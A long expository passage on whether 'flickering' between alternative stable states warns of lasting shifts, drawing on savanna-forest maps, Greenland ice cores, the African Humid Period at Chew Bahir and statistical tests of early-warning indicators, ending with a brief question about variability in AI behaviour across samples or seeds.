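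Zwaan and colleagues conclude that terrain explains about half of the local mixing, which may be an overestimate. They drew training and test squares from the same landscape, so a smoothly varying measure such as height relative to the surrounding five kilometres could partly indicate a patch's location to the model, whatever the measure's ecological effect. The model was also most accurate in the flattest landscapes, and in the most predictable landscapes the forest stood on higher ground. Zwaan and colleagues suggest that floods keep trees out of the low ground there. But their elevation map comes from data that originally included the trees. The corrected map still has an error of about 2.9 metres in forests, and any tree height left in it would make a forest on flat land look like a low hill.

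They do not rule out feedbacks. Forest often ends sharply where the ground slopes gently, which suggests that fire sharpens a boundary set by the terrain. But at scales of 10 kilometres and above, they no longer see forest and savanna as alternative stable states, citing their own earlier work. Modellers have not given up the idea, and *Spatial modeling of forest-savanna bistability* (2026) still takes the two peaks as its starting point.

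Neighbouring places also affect each other, so comparing them is a poor substitute for comparing separate histories. In simple spatial models, forest spreads into savanna above a certain level of wetness and savanna spreads into forest below it, so the border between them can stay still only at that level. Higgins and colleagues add that other spatial processes can instead widen the range of conditions in which the two coexist. Where patches of forest and savanna sit side by side across a wide range of rainfall, something else, such as terrain, probably holds their borders in place.

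### Does any single place switch back and forth?

Suppose half of a thousand sites are forest and half savanna. The snapshot looks the same whether every site has been in its state for millennia or changes every decade. A second image would help. If sites switch at random and stay equally long in each state on average, the expected results after 20 years are:

| Mean dwell time in each state | Sites in the other state 20 years later |
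|---|---|
| 10 years | 49% |
| 100 years | 16% |
| 1,000 years | 2% |

However, if each image misclassifies 5% of sites at random, about 9.5% of sites will seem to change between two images even if none did. Slow switching would be hard to detect this way, and showing that a particular site switched and returned takes at least three images.

Repeat images show which way cover is drifting. *Hydroclimatic adaptation critical to the resilience of tropical forests* (2022) compares tree cover in 2000–2002 with 2017–2019 for a million squares in South America and a million in Africa, and treats the levels of cover that changed least as the stable ones. The amount of change is a better measure of stability than how common each level is, but two periods are too few to reveal flickering.

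Longer records show mostly one-way change or leave the cause of change unclear. In Mpem-Djim National Park in Cameroon, four decades of observations show many changes from savanna to forest and almost none back. Higgins and colleagues list several possible reasons, including a lasting change in the driver, since people may have started burning less often or in a different season. *Significant Land Cover Transitions and Regional Acceleration at the Continental Scale* (2026) finds large exchanges in both directions between African shrubland and grassland over four decades. But regional totals can balance even if each place changes only once, and neither shrubland nor grassland is closed forest.

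Pollen in lake mud gives a much longer record. Aleman and others examined 25 pollen cores from the part of Africa where they thought both states possible, and 16 showed a change of state. Higgins and colleagues argue that this cannot settle the matter, because a site with two stable states should stay in one until something pushes it into the other, so both change and constancy are consistent with the theory. Later researchers compared vegetation, fire and rainfall records for seven sites, spanning a period when Africa was about 280 millimetres a year wetter than it is now. Vegetation followed rainfall only some of the time, but where it did not, it might have been more sensitive to something else, such as the length of the dry season or carbon dioxide.

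Field experiments have not filled the gap. Higgins and colleagues reviewed seven African studies that others had cited as evidence for two states. Most of the studies tested what happens when people keep fire out. The review divided them into twelve cases and judged seven consistent with two states and five inconsistent. In none of the twelve was it clear that the new vegetation would last without further intervention. Keeping fire out for decades may amount to changing the driver, so it is weaker evidence than the short fish removals that kept lakes clear. Few of these sites have a known history, and trees that return after fire stops may only be regrowing on land that was forest before.

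### What a single snapshot can support

Two peaks in tree cover that stay in place across a wide range of rainfall are a good reason to suspect two stable states. The case is stronger if the gap between the peaks also appears in data from a different instrument, and if the places compared have similar soil, terrain and land use. Present evidence is stronger for patches a few kilometres across than for whole regions of Africa. Nijp, Temme and colleagues argue in *Spatial early warning signals for impending regime shifts* (2019) that showing hysteresis from maps also requires places where the pressure has been rising and others where it has been falling, a combination that is hard to find while the whole world is warming.

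A snapshot cannot reveal flickering, because flickering happens in one system over time. For the same reason, comparing AI models trained from different seeds at a single moment cannot reveal it. A snapshot also cannot show that a particular forest is about to collapse. By Hirota's second measure, a forest's resilience depends only on its rainfall, so a forest that lost trees every year under steady rainfall would keep the same score until it became savanna.

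## Did past climates flicker before they changed?

Satellite maps show tree cover in many places over a couple of decades, whereas an ice core records the climate at one place over tens of thousands of years. Snow on central Greenland turns to ice in yearly layers, which preserve dust, acids and other traces of past climates. Lake mud can also record past climates where it builds up fast enough. Researchers can look directly for switching between climate states in these records.

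### The conductivity of Greenland ice

Flickering got its name from measurements of electrical conductivity in GISP2, an American ice core. According to Cox's *Climate Crash* (2005), the geologist Kendrick Taylor ran electrodes along the smoothed side of the core in a snow trench and got more than 15 readings for every yearly layer, even in ice more than 10,000 years old. Around the main climate changes, the readings jumped between high and low values. Taylor wrote that part of the climate system was behaving "like a flickering switch that fluctuates between two states before stabilizing".

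The conductivity of ice depends mainly on its acidity, because protons carry the current. Nitric and sulphuric acid raise the conductivity, and carbonate dust lowers it by neutralising the acid. The air was dustier in cold periods, so ice from then is alkaline and conducts poorly, while ice from warm periods is acidic and conducts well. Taylor and colleagues therefore interpreted each jump in conductivity as a sudden change in the amount of dust, and so in the winds that carried it.

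However, conductivity does not change in proportion to dust. Suppose an ice layer contains 100 units of acid. Dust that neutralises 90 units leaves 10 to carry current, enough to neutralise 99 leaves 1, and enough to neutralise 101 leaves none. So when the ice is close to neutral, a slight change in dust can almost switch the current on or off.

Taylor and colleagues had mentioned this problem as a caveat, but Barker (2005) was the first to compare conductivity and chemistry in detail, in *The 'flickering switch' of late Pleistocene climate change revisited*. He estimated the balance of acids and bases from published measurements of the same core, and found that conductivity rises more than a hundredfold as the ice turns from alkaline to acidic. The flickers occurred when the ice was close to neutral, while the chemistry changed more smoothly. During one warm spell of the last ice age, the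 ice barely became acidic and its chemistry varied little around the neutral point, yet its conductivity flickered throughout.

One objection is that the chemical samples were too coarse to show rapid swings. The conductivity readings were a millimetre apart, or 15 a year, while each chemical sample was 20 centimetres long and covered about 13 years, enough to average out a swing of 5 or 10 years. Barker averaged the conductivity over the same 20-centimetre pieces and found that the hundredfold changes remained. This only partly answers the objection, because the highest values dominate an average of conductivity. If a tenth of a piece conducts 100 times as well as the rest, the piece's average conductivity is about 11 times as high as it would otherwise be, but its average chemistry moves only a tenth of the way from one state to the other. Brief but real swings in dust could therefore show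 up in the averaged conductivity and be almost invisible in the chemistry.

The four isolated conductivity peaks just before the Bølling warming, about 14,700 years ago, are better evidence for Barker's interpretation. Each lasted 5 to 10 years. Dust should have decreased if the climate had briefly warmed each time, but calcium and a light-scattering measurement of particles both indicate that it increased during three of the peaks. Sulphate also rose during several of them, and calcium fell relative to sulphate in all four. Barker suggested that volcanic eruptions had added sulphuric acid to the snow, and that the extra particles were ash. Volcanic sulphate appears throughout the 110,000-year record, but it generally made the conductivity flicker only when the ice was already close to neutral.

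Barker accepted that the peaks record real events. They line up to within about a year between GISP2 and GRIP, a European core about 30 kilometres away, and also appear in a third core, NGRIP, more than 300 kilometres away. He could not explain why the eruptions would have been so regular, with 30 to 35 years between peaks. He stressed that the climate can change extremely fast. At the start of another warm spell, calcium in the GRIP core dropped in two steps that together took only five years. His criticism therefore removes most of the evidence that the climate jumped back and forth, but leaves the evidence for rapid one-way jumps.

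### Two climates during the last ice age

Greenland's slower swings provide much better evidence for two states. During the Dansgaard–Oeschger events of the last ice age, the North Atlantic region warmed abruptly, by 5 to 10 °C within a few decades. It then cooled gradually for hundreds or thousands of years, often followed by a jump back to cold conditions. The main proxy for these temperatures is the ratio of heavy to light oxygen in the ice. Many climate scientists link the events to changes in the Atlantic currents that carry heat north.

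Ditlevsen, Kristensen and Andersen, in *The recurrence time of Dansgaard-Oeschger events*, counted 27 such warmings between 90,000 and 12,000 years ago, on average 2,800 years apart. They point out that the two climates are clearest in the record of calcium, another proxy for dust, whose values have a distribution with two peaks.

Noise that varies with the state can produce two peaks, so it helps to have evidence that does not depend on how often each value occurs. Gottwald (2020), in *A model for Dansgaard-Oeschger events and millennial-scale abrupt climate change*, used almost 80,000 calcium values, about a year apart, to estimate the average change that followed each calcium level. The resulting potential had two valleys, and the cold one was more stable. His analysis also suggested that the disturbances included occasional very large jumps. Such a jump could carry the climate over the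 ridge all at once, so the earlier formula for waiting times would not apply.

A second valley in the estimated potential does not prove that the climate had two stable states, though. Gottwald also built a model of the ocean, atmosphere and sea ice that produces similar warmings without any change in outside conditions. Bursts in sea-ice cover push the modelled ocean out of a stable cold state into a warm one that is unstable, so the ocean cannot stay there. A record can therefore look as if it has two states when only one is stable.

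The number of states also seems to have changed over time. Using potential analysis on the GRIP and NGRIP oxygen records, Livina and colleagues usually found two states between 60,000 and 25,000 years ago. By about 25,000 years ago, shortly before the ice sheets reached their greatest extent, the method detected only one. GRIP's calcium record also showed the loss of the second state. A second state reappeared in both oxygen records around 12,000 years ago, and the last 10,000 years have had one state. Livina and colleagues suggested that ice volume drove these changes, with intermediate ice sheets allowing both a cold and a warm climate, the largest ones only a cold climate, and today's only a warm one.

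These counts are based on few switches. The longest windows covered 20,000 years, about seven times the average wait between warmings. A warming about 23,400 years ago also needs explaining, because it came after the warm state had apparently disappeared. Livina and colleagues proposed that disturbances could still push the climate into warm conditions but that it could no longer stay there.

Cimatoribus and colleagues also found two states before about 22,000 years ago and one afterwards, using the embedding test. They analysed the NGRIP oxygen record, as Livina and colleagues had, so their result is more a check on the method than independent evidence. They added that the disturbances may instead have become weaker. In that case, the warm state could still have existed without the climate reaching it.

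If the warm state did disappear, the whole series of Dansgaard–Oeschger events fits the definition of flickering quite well. The climate switched repeatedly between two states and then settled in the cold one. Livina and colleagues noticed that the warm periods became shorter as the ice sheets approached their maximum, as the two-valley model predicts for a state whose valley is becoming shallower. This flickering would have lasted tens of thousands of years before the warm state disappeared. It doesn't show whether any warning signs preceded each individual warming.

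### Did noise alone cause the warmings?

A warming could have happened because the cold state was disappearing or because a large disturbance pushed the climate out of a cold state that remained stable. Ditlevsen and Johnsen (2010), in *Tipping points*, simulated both possibilities with a two-valley model. In one simulation the driver moved towards the fold, and variance and autocorrelation rose before the jump. In the other the driver stayed fixed, stronger noise caused the jump, and neither indicator rose beforehand. They accepted only a rise in both as a sign of an approaching fold, because slower recovery raises both. In the NGRIP oxygen record, they found no significant rise in both before any of the warmings. They concluded that noise had caused the jumps and that there was little prospect of predicting them.

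The timing of the warmings also supports the noise explanation. Some researchers had found a cycle of about 1,470 years, with no warming in some cycles. Ditlevsen and colleagues traced the evidence for it largely to three evenly spaced warmings in the GISP2 core and to how earlier analyses had selected events. Averaging the record over 200 years hides short warmings, which makes the intervals between the remaining ones look more regular. Using 30-year averages, they recovered several short events, and the intervals then closely followed an exponential distribution, as expected from random switching. They could not exclude a weak cycle. In their simulations, they ruled out with 98% confidence only a cycle strong enough that, at its peak, the expected wait for a jump in one direction was at least 2.2 times as long as for a jump in the other.

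Cimatoribus and colleagues disagreed about the cause. They argued for averaging the indicators over all the events, because noise can hide the warning before a single one. In these averages, variance and autocorrelation rose from about 1,800 to 250 years before the warmings, and the researchers estimated the chance of such a trend arising at random at around 1%. They favoured either a fold or stochastic resonance, in which a periodic driver repeatedly lowers the ridge without removing the valley, and noise causes most of the jumps while the ridge is low.

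Their average is hard to interpret because some intervals between warmings were shorter than 1,800 years, so the early part of the average includes fewer events than the late part. The data before each warming could also start as early as 100 years after the previous warming, and so include much of the warm period that followed it. If warm and cold climates differ in variability, the average could rise because the climate had turned cold in more of the events, even if the cold state was not becoming less stable.

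Sørbye, Myrvoll-Nilsen and Rue (2026), in *Bayesian identification of early warning signals for long-range dependent climatic time series*, analysed only the cold period before each of 17 warmings. Their model let the strength of the fluctuations change separately from their memory, which is how long past values influence later ones. For each period they calculated the probability that memory had increased, and counted 0.95 or more as a warning signal. None of the 17 periods gave a signal, and the highest probability was 0.897. Two similar analyses in 2025, by Myrvoll-Nilsen and others and by Hallali and others, had found rising autocorrelation in five of the periods. When Sørbye and colleagues let the strength of the fluctuations vary in one of those earlier models, only one detection remained. They considered it spurious because it came from a period with just 70 measurements.

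The absence of a signal is weaker evidence than it seems, because 13 of the 17 periods had fewer than 500 measurements. In simulated series of 500 measurements, many with only small increases in memory, the method detected about half of the increases. With 200 measurements, it detected fewer than a third. It very rarely raised a false alarm. The analysis also looked for slowing down, so it could not have shown whether the climate flickered. *Inconclusive early warning signals for Dansgaard-Oeschger events across Greenland ice cores* (Hummel, Boers and Rypdal, 2025) compared several cores and also found no consistent warning.

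Lohmann (2025), in *Direct test for critical slowing down before Dansgaard-Oeschger events*, measured recovery directly, using volcanic eruptions as the disturbance. The eruptions came from a list of 780 large ones that other researchers had identified from sulphur in the NGRIP core. Individual eruptions vary greatly, but the average disturbance over many of them is roughly constant. Lohmann measured how eight proxies returned to normal after eruptions early, midway and late in each cold or warm period, leaving out eruptions during the jumps between periods. Recovery did not slow as the abrupt warmings approached. Before the abrupt coolings, some important proxies reacted more strongly to eruptions and recovered more slowly.

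*Statistical precursor signals for Dansgaard–Oeschger cooling transitions* also reports significant warning signals before the coolings. The warm state may therefore have gradually become less stable before each cooling, while the cold state may have changed little in stability until something pushed the climate out of it. A noise-driven warming can happen without earlier excursions, so a lack of flickering before it would not be surprising.

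Almost all of Lohmann's proxies showed rising variance or autocorrelation before both kinds of jump, though only weakly before the warmings. But many of the proxies with these signals did not recover more slowly from eruptions, and some without them did. The usual indicators can evidently be a poor guide to recovery even when the data come from a single high-quality core, which is a reason for caution with other records.

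### The drying of North and East Africa

From about 15,000 to 5,000 years ago, much of the Sahara had lakes and grassland. Summer sunlight in the northern hemisphere weakened by 7 to 8% over about 6,000 years as the Earth's orbit changed, but the drying took much less time, perhaps under 200 years in western Africa and up to 1,000 years in the east. A common explanation is a feedback between plants and rain. Vegetation is darker than sand, so it absorbs more sunlight and strengthens the monsoon, and it also returns water to the air. Losing vegetation reduces rainfall, which kills more vegetation.

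In *Early warning signals of the termination of the African Humid Period(s)* (2024), Trauth, Asrat and colleagues describe what they consider flickering in mud from Chew Bahir, a dried-out lake basin in southern Ethiopia. They use potassium as a proxy for dryness because clay minerals in the mud took up more of it as the lake shrank and its water became saltier and more alkaline. At the end of the humid period, the record shows at least 14 droughts, which lasted 20 to 80 years each and recurred about every 160 years. After about 6,000 years ago, it also shows seven wet spells of similar length and spacing. The climate thus seems to have gone from wet with dry interruptions to dry with wet ones, as would be expected from flickering.

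The main transition took roughly 1,000 years, but fourteen droughts 160 years apart span about 2,100 years. A line fitted to the potassium record puts the transition between 6,400 and 5,100 years ago, which means many of the droughts came before it. Trauth and colleagues report that the flickering began more than 1,000 years before the transition, though they acknowledge that noise makes it hard to say exactly when the climate tipped. In an earlier conference abstract, *Early Warning Signals for the Termination of the African Humid Period(s)* (2023), they estimated that the transition took about 880 years and placed the wet spells after it.

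Trauth and colleagues analysed this transition in a single core, CB01, to avoid the artefacts that joining several short cores can create. Mud also built up faster there, so CB01 shows short droughts better than the other cores. The team interpolated the record to one value every ten years, so a 20-year drought covers only about two points.

#### A regular rhythm

The droughts are surprisingly regular for random switching, with a reported spacing of 160 years, give or take 40. If noise alone switched the climate, the lengths of the droughts and of the wet periods between them would each follow an exponential distribution. The table compares the reported spacing with what noise alone would produce if droughts averaged 50 years and wet periods 110. It treats the reported 40 years as the standard deviation of a normal distribution.

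| Interval from one drought to the next | Random switching | Reported spacing |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 160 years | 160 years |
| Standard deviation | 121 years | 40 years |
| Intervals of 120 to 200 years | 26% | 68% |
| Intervals under 60 years | 19% | under 1% |
| Intervals over 300 years | 12% | under 1% |

If the spacing were 160 ± 40 years, about nine of the 13 intervals would fall between 120 and 200 years. Random switching would put that many in this range only about once in 800 cases.

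Part of the regularity may come from the record itself, because two droughts 20 years apart could look like one. This would remove the shortest intervals, as smoothing did in the Greenland record. Dating errors are a less likely cause, since uneven build-up of mud would usually make regular droughts look irregular.

The constant spacing is also hard to reconcile with a changing driver. In the two-valley model, dwell times change several-fold as one valley becomes shallower. The Chew Bahir droughts came at roughly the same intervals for about two thousand years while sunlight weakened, and the wet spells near the end were similarly spaced.

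A cycle explains these features more easily. Trauth and colleagues themselves call the droughts cyclic. They made recurrence plots, which compare each moment in a record with every other and mark the similar pairs. Parallel diagonal lines mean that a sequence of conditions repeats, and the plots show them between about 8,000 and 5,500 years ago. The cycle could come from inside the climate system, like the seven-year alternation in some shallow lakes, or from a regular outside influence. It could produce regular droughts without a second stable state, but the droughts could still be visits to one if a cyclic driver repeatedly brought the climate close to the ridge and noise carried it over.

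We can't tell from the regularity which of these is right, but we might be able to tell from the depth of the droughts. If the climate flickered, the potassium level during a drought should reach the level of the later dry period and stay there for a while. If potassium moved only part of the way to that level, a cycle around the wet state would be the simpler explanation.

#### Simulations and earlier transitions

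A climate simulation offers some support for flickering. Trauth and colleagues compared the record with a 10,000-year run of HadCM3, a model of the atmosphere, ocean and vegetation. Only one of the model's four versions flickered. Its modellers had used evidence from the mid-Holocene, about 6,000 years ago, to adjust how it handles rising air and vegetation. It was also the only version that produced a convincing green Sahara, so the other three had no proper wet state to switch from. The flickering version also matched reconstructions of rainfall in north-western Africa that the modellers had not used to adjust it.

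Dry episodes in this simulation recurred about every 150 years, close to the spacing at Chew Bahir. The match supports the view that the rhythm is real, but not that it came from random switching, which would have produced irregular intervals in the model too. The simulation included changes in the sun's output and volcanic eruptions, but in separate tests neither markedly altered the modelled climate of northern Africa. The rhythm may therefore come from processes inside the model, though Trauth and colleagues do not identify them.

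Earlier transitions at Chew Bahir look similar. The long cores from the basin go back about 620,000 years, and Trauth and colleagues describe a drying about 379,000 years ago as almost a perfect copy of the recent one. They measured it in a different core with a different scanner, so a fault in one instrument is unlikely to have caused both patterns. It also happened before people kept livestock, which counts against the idea that herders caused the recent drying. But the diagonal lines for the older transition are less clear. The resemblance also does not show how often the climate fluctuated in this way without drying permanently, which determines how many false alarms the pattern would give.

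Evidence from other places is mixed. Trauth and colleagues cite a sediment core from near the Nile delta that records droughts of similar length and spacing, but about 1,550 years earlier. This suggests that the rhythm was not unique to one lake or closely tied to when Chew Bahir dried out.

Trauth and colleagues also misstate the standard theory, writing that critical slowing down reduces variability and autocorrelation, when it increases both. The same error appears in the University of Potsdam's *It Flickers, Then It Tips*, a summary for the public. The error does not affect their argument for flickering, which is based on the droughts and wet spells rather than on trends in variability or autocorrelation.

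It is less certain that the region had two stable states. Collins, Prange and colleagues (2017), in *Rapid termination of the African Humid Period triggered by northern high-latitude cooling*, studied leaf waxes in a sea-floor core from the Gulf of Guinea and found rapid drying between 5,800 and 4,800 years ago. They attributed it to cooling in the far north, which changed the winds over Africa and reduced rainfall, with feedbacks amplifying the loss. They noted that many vegetation records show no collapse and that other African records show gradual drying or drying at different times. In the climate models available to them, the feedback between plants and rain was too weak to switch the climate abruptly from wet to dry, but it is strong enough in the version of HadCM3 that flickers. If the real feedback was too weak, the Chew Bahir droughts were dry spells in a climate with a single, gradually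 drying state, and something other than switching between two states produced their rhythm.

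## How reliable is flickering as a warning?

The droughts at Chew Bahir would be a useful warning only if such droughts were usually followed by a lasting change. Flickering is good evidence that a system has another state, weaker evidence that its present state is becoming less stable, and poor evidence that a lasting shift is near.

### What flickering is evidence for

Repeated visits to another state are close to direct evidence that it exists, if the system stays there for much longer than it takes to recover from an ordinary disturbance. A regular cycle, noise that varies with the state, or a proxy that exaggerates small changes can produce a similar pattern. Analysts can check for all of these if the record is long enough.

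The stability of the system's present state is harder to judge, because a system leaves a valley more often if the valley gets shallower or the noise gets stronger. In the two-valley model at h = 0, raising σ from 0.35 to 0.5 makes the system leave each state eight times as often without changing the landscape. One could call both states less stable whatever the cause, but the cause affects what happens next. If bad weather caused the extra switching in a lake, it will stop when the weather calms, whereas if rising nutrient input caused it, the clear state may be disappearing.

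Dwell times can help separate the two causes. Stronger noise shortens stays in both states, while a rising driver shortens stays in the old state and lengthens stays in the new one. But dwell times vary a lot by chance. With five complete stays before the change and five after, a fourfold drop in the average only just reaches the usual 5% significance level, and few real records contain that many stays.

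Whether a shift is near depends mostly on what the driver does next, which a record of the state cannot show. If the phosphorus input to the flickering simulated lakes had risen half as fast, they would have flickered for roughly twice as long before the clear state disappeared. If it had stopped rising at 0.50, they could have flickered indefinitely. Someone who measured only the phosphorus in the water might not be able to tell these cases apart for a long time.

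### Flickering without a shift, and shifts without flickering

| What happens | When to expect it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The system flickers, then settles in the new state | The noise can carry it over the ridge, and the driver moves slowly towards the fold | Simulated lakes with strong noise and rising input |
| The system flickers but does not settle | The driver stops or turns back | Simulated lakes with strong noise and fixed input |
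| The system shifts without flickering | The noise is weak, the driver moves fast, or one large shock causes the shift | Simulated lakes with weak noise |
| The record seems to flicker, but the system has one stable state | A cycle, state-dependent noise or a non-linear proxy imitates switching | Electrical conductivity of Greenland ice |

There are few clear real-world examples of flickering followed by a lasting shift. Edible dormice are one, since their body temperature switches back and forth shortly before they hibernate. But dormice hibernate every year, so the shift was expected anyway. The Dansgaard–Oeschger events in Greenland may be another, if the warm state really did disappear about 25,000 years ago. In that case, the climate was already switching back and forth 50,000 years ago, about 25,000 years before it settled, so the flickering didn't mean that a lasting shift was close.

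A system can tip without flickering first in several ways. If the driver crosses the bistable range quickly compared with the dwell times, the system usually jumps once and never returns. *Ruelle–Pollicott Theory for Metastable Systems* (2026) describes two other ways. In shock-induced tipping, a single disturbance carries the system into the other basin. In rate-induced tipping, the old state still exists, but the driver changes so quickly that the state moves faster than the system can follow, and the system ends up in the other basin.

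A shift can also spread from a neighbouring area. Boettiger, Ross and Hastings (2013), in *Early warning signals*, describe vegetation models in which each place has two states and influences its neighbours. Once rainfall passes a certain value, a local collapse spreads outwards, even if every place is far from its own fold. A monitoring plot in its path would probably record a single jump rather than flickering.

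### The trouble with studying known shifts

Most research on warning signals starts with a record known to contain a shift and looks for signs before it. This approach can show how often a sign precedes a shift, but not how often it appears without one. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012) concludes that this approach had led researchers to largely overlook false alarms.

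The chance of seeing a warning before a collapse is different from the chance of a collapse after a warning. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, compare confusing the two to a mistake in a 1968 California criminal case. An expert witness testified that a randomly chosen person had less than a 1 in 12 million chance of matching the culprit's description, and the lower court convicted a man who matched it. But several people in a city of millions might match, so the small chance of a match did not make the man's innocence equally unlikely, and the state's supreme court reversed the verdict.

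Boettiger and Hastings tested how much this matters with a simulated animal population that dies out if it falls below a threshold. Birth and death rates stayed constant, so nothing was pushing the population towards a fold. Over 50,000 time units, 266 of 1,000 simulated populations collapsed by chance. (The paper also gives the number of runs as 20,000.) They measured the trends in variance and autocorrelation over the 500 time points before each collapse. Many of the collapsed populations had much stronger upward trends than identical populations that survived.

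Although these populations did collapse, Boettiger and Hastings argue that a collapse was still unlikely at the moment of the forecast, because the population was being pulled strongly back towards its stable size. The sample included only the unusual runs in which it kept falling. They had more success with a fitted model of an approaching fold, which estimates whether the driver is moving. None of its 266 estimates differed from zero, though they warn that this method may also be subject to the bias.

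The same bias can create a false case of flickering followed by a shift. In the two-valley model with h fixed at 0, a record of 10,000 time units contains about 19 visits to the new state. About one visit in twenty lasts more than three times the mean, so there is a 62% chance that at least one of the 19 does. A researcher who cut the record off during such a visit would see a system that flickered and then settled in the new state, although the driver had not changed.

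### How often would a warning be right?

In a hypothetical example, ecologists watch 1,000 lakes for ten years, and 50 shift to a lasting murky state. Flickering occurs in 60% of the lakes that shift and 10% of those that do not.

| | Flickered | Did not flicker | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Did not shift | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Of the 125 lakes that flickered, 30 (24%) shifted, compared with 2.3% of the lakes that did not flicker. The other 95 warnings were false. Researchers who studied only the 50 lakes that shifted would find flickering in 60% of them and miss the 95 lakes that flickered without shifting. If they added 50 lakes that did not shift, they would find about 30 flickering lakes that shifted and 5 that did not. Unless they accounted for how rare shifts are, they might conclude that 86% of flickering lakes shift.

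At these rates, flickering multiplies the odds of a shift by six, because it is six times as common in lakes that shift as in lakes that don't. If 1% of lakes shift, a flickering lake has about a 6% chance of shifting. If 20% shift, the chance is 60%. Knowing about the driver changes the estimate of how many lakes will shift, so flickering is much more worrying in a lake whose nutrient input has been rising for decades than in one whose input is steady.

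A warning with a 24% chance of being right is still worth acting on if a reliable remedy exists and the collapse would cost more than about four times as much as the remedy.

### Why the usual indicators miss shifts and raise false alarms

In models, variance and autocorrelation can rise before changes that are neither sudden nor hard to reverse. Kéfi, Dakos and colleagues (2013), in *Early warning signals also precede non-catastrophic transitions*, modelled vegetation under increasing grazing. They varied how much vegetation the land could support, so that the vegetation collapsed at a fold, declined steeply but continuously, or declined gently. Both indicators rose in all three cases, though less steeply in the gentle decline.

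Kéfi and colleagues concluded that these indicators show that something is happening, but not what kind of change is coming or when. Flickering is better evidence of the kind of change, because a system with only one stable state has no other stable state to flicker to. They list distributions with several peaks among the ways to judge whether an abrupt shift is possible, but note that such methods need detailed knowledge of the system's history or mechanisms. Flickering is no better than the other indicators at showing when a shift will come.

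A collapse can also happen without a rise in either indicator. Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos (2013), in *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning*, modelled a predator that eats adult prey but not juveniles. The predator population collapses at a fold as its death rate rises. When random disturbances affected only the adult prey, or all three groups in the same way, autocorrelation fell in every group as the collapse approached. When disturbances affected only the juveniles, the indicators rose in the juveniles but not in the predator.

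This is because a system with several variables can recover slowly from one combination of changes and quickly from all the others. Here the slow combination was almost entirely a change in juvenile numbers, so disturbing the adults revealed little of the slowing. This probably matters for flickering too, since noise has to push a system towards the ridge to carry it across. Very close to the fold, disturbances to the juveniles caused swings so large that the full model would have switched states, while equal disturbances to the adults did not.

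### Tests on many real systems

Gsell, Scharfenberger and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluating early-warning indicators of critical transitions in natural aquatic ecosystems*, examined long records from five lakes that experts believed had gone through critical transitions. They looked for trends before the shift in 16 series of measurements, such as water clarity and the abundance of particular plankton. They tested autocorrelation, standard deviation, skewness and the density ratio (which compares slow fluctuations with fast ones), but not flickering.

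At least one indicator changed as expected in 14 of the 16 series, which is about what chance would produce. Autocorrelation and the density ratio moved in the same direction in every series, so they count as one indicator. If that indicator, the standard deviation and the skewness had each gone up or down at random, at least one would have changed as expected in seven-eighths of the series on average, or 14. Only 3 of the 64 trends were significant in more than half of the comparisons with simulated series. Gsell and colleagues also lacked comparable lakes that had not shifted, so they could not measure false alarms in real lakes.

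O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, used plankton records from nine lakes and first identified which changes were critical transitions. To qualify, plankton density had to change abruptly, both over time and in its response to environmental conditions, and the distribution of densities had to have two peaks. Only four of the 18 plankton groups qualified, which left 44 series leading up to a critical transition and 242 others.

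None of the indicators they report results for counts switches between states. They tested the usual indicators, versions that combine many species, and an existing neural network called EWSNet. They used bimodality to help decide which lakes had shifted, but not as a warning. They chose the data processing that worked best on the lakes that had shifted, so the results are a best case. The most successful approach combined several species and used all the data up to each point in time. It classified about 59% of cases correctly with monthly data and 71% with yearly data, but the uncertainty ranges for both estimates included 50%.

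In one version, the neural network correctly classified 92% of the monthly series that led to a transition but only 20% of those that did not. For 44 series with a transition and 242 without, those rates would give about 234 alarms, of which about 40, or 17%, would be correct. Choosing series at random would be correct 15% of the time. With the data scaled differently, the network correctly classified 77% of the series without a transition but only 12% of those with one.

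A newer study, *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026), included survivors from the start. It used temperature records from ten beehives in northern Italy. Five had heavy infestations of a parasitic mite and eventually collapsed, while the other five were treated and survived. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation of the two groups, variance scored 0.32 with daily data and 0.53 with measurements every 20 minutes. Autocorrelation scored 0.48 and 0.38. A fall in average temperature did better, at 0.57 with daily data and 0.66 with 20-minute data, although ten hives are too few to estimate any of these scores well.

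Proverbio and colleagues did not test flickering either, and their models suggest that it would not occur, because the colony never has two stable sizes at the same death rate of foraging bees. As that rate rises, the colony shrinks smoothly to nothing. The usual indicators could still rise in principle, but in simulations they needed about 1,600 days of data to become significant, and none of the one-year records gave a lasting signal.

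These tests are therefore only indirect evidence about flickering. In a well-sampled record, flickering raises variance and autocorrelation, so if lakes often flickered before they shifted, Gsell and colleagues should have found more consistent rises. But they used fortnightly or monthly data, which could have missed brief visits to another state.

The neural network that Babazadeh Maghsoodlo and colleagues trained is the closest thing to a direct test of flickering. However, the driver was moving towards a tipping point in every simulated record that flickered, so the test shows that the network can recognise switching, but not that it can distinguish a system about to settle from one that will flicker indefinitely. The network flagged three of the five real records, but all five contained a transition, so they cannot show how often it would raise a false alarm.

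### Do the signals measure resilience instead?

Marten Scheffer, whose group did much to popularise the signals, agrees that they cannot predict when a shift will happen. When Resource (2017), the magazine of Wageningen University, asked him about the results from Gsell's team, he said that nobody can predict a shift because chance plays a part, but that ecologists can measure whether a system is losing or gaining vitality. To avoid misunderstanding, he said, "we no longer speak of early warning signals but of indicators of resilience".

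This answers the complaint that the signals do not show when a shift will come. It also fits the results from Kéfi and colleagues, in which the indicators rose whenever the vegetation became more sensitive to disturbance, whether or not a collapse followed.

But the new name implies that the indicators track how well a system recovers, and that also needs testing. They often did not when Lohmann checked them against volcanic eruptions recorded in Greenland ice. *Data gaps and outliers distort critical-slowing-down-based resilience indicators* reports that poor data can also cause errors.

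Experiments on whole lakes offer the defenders better support. In *Early warnings of cyanobacterial blooms in lakes*, researchers added nutrients to lakes on six occasions and compared the indicators with those in an untreated lake. Cyanobacteria, bacteria that behave much like algae, bloomed five times. At least one indicator gave warning of the peak in all but one instance, and larger blooms came with more warnings. But the added nutrients made a bloom likely from the start, so an alarm that went off every time would have been right in five cases out of six.

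## Are AI behaviours that vary between samples or seeds a kind of flickering?

A lake that is murky today will probably be murky next week. Flickering depends on this persistence, because without it a record would contain scattered readings rather than periods spent in either state. Whether AI behaviour is comparable therefore depends on what persists from one observation to the next.

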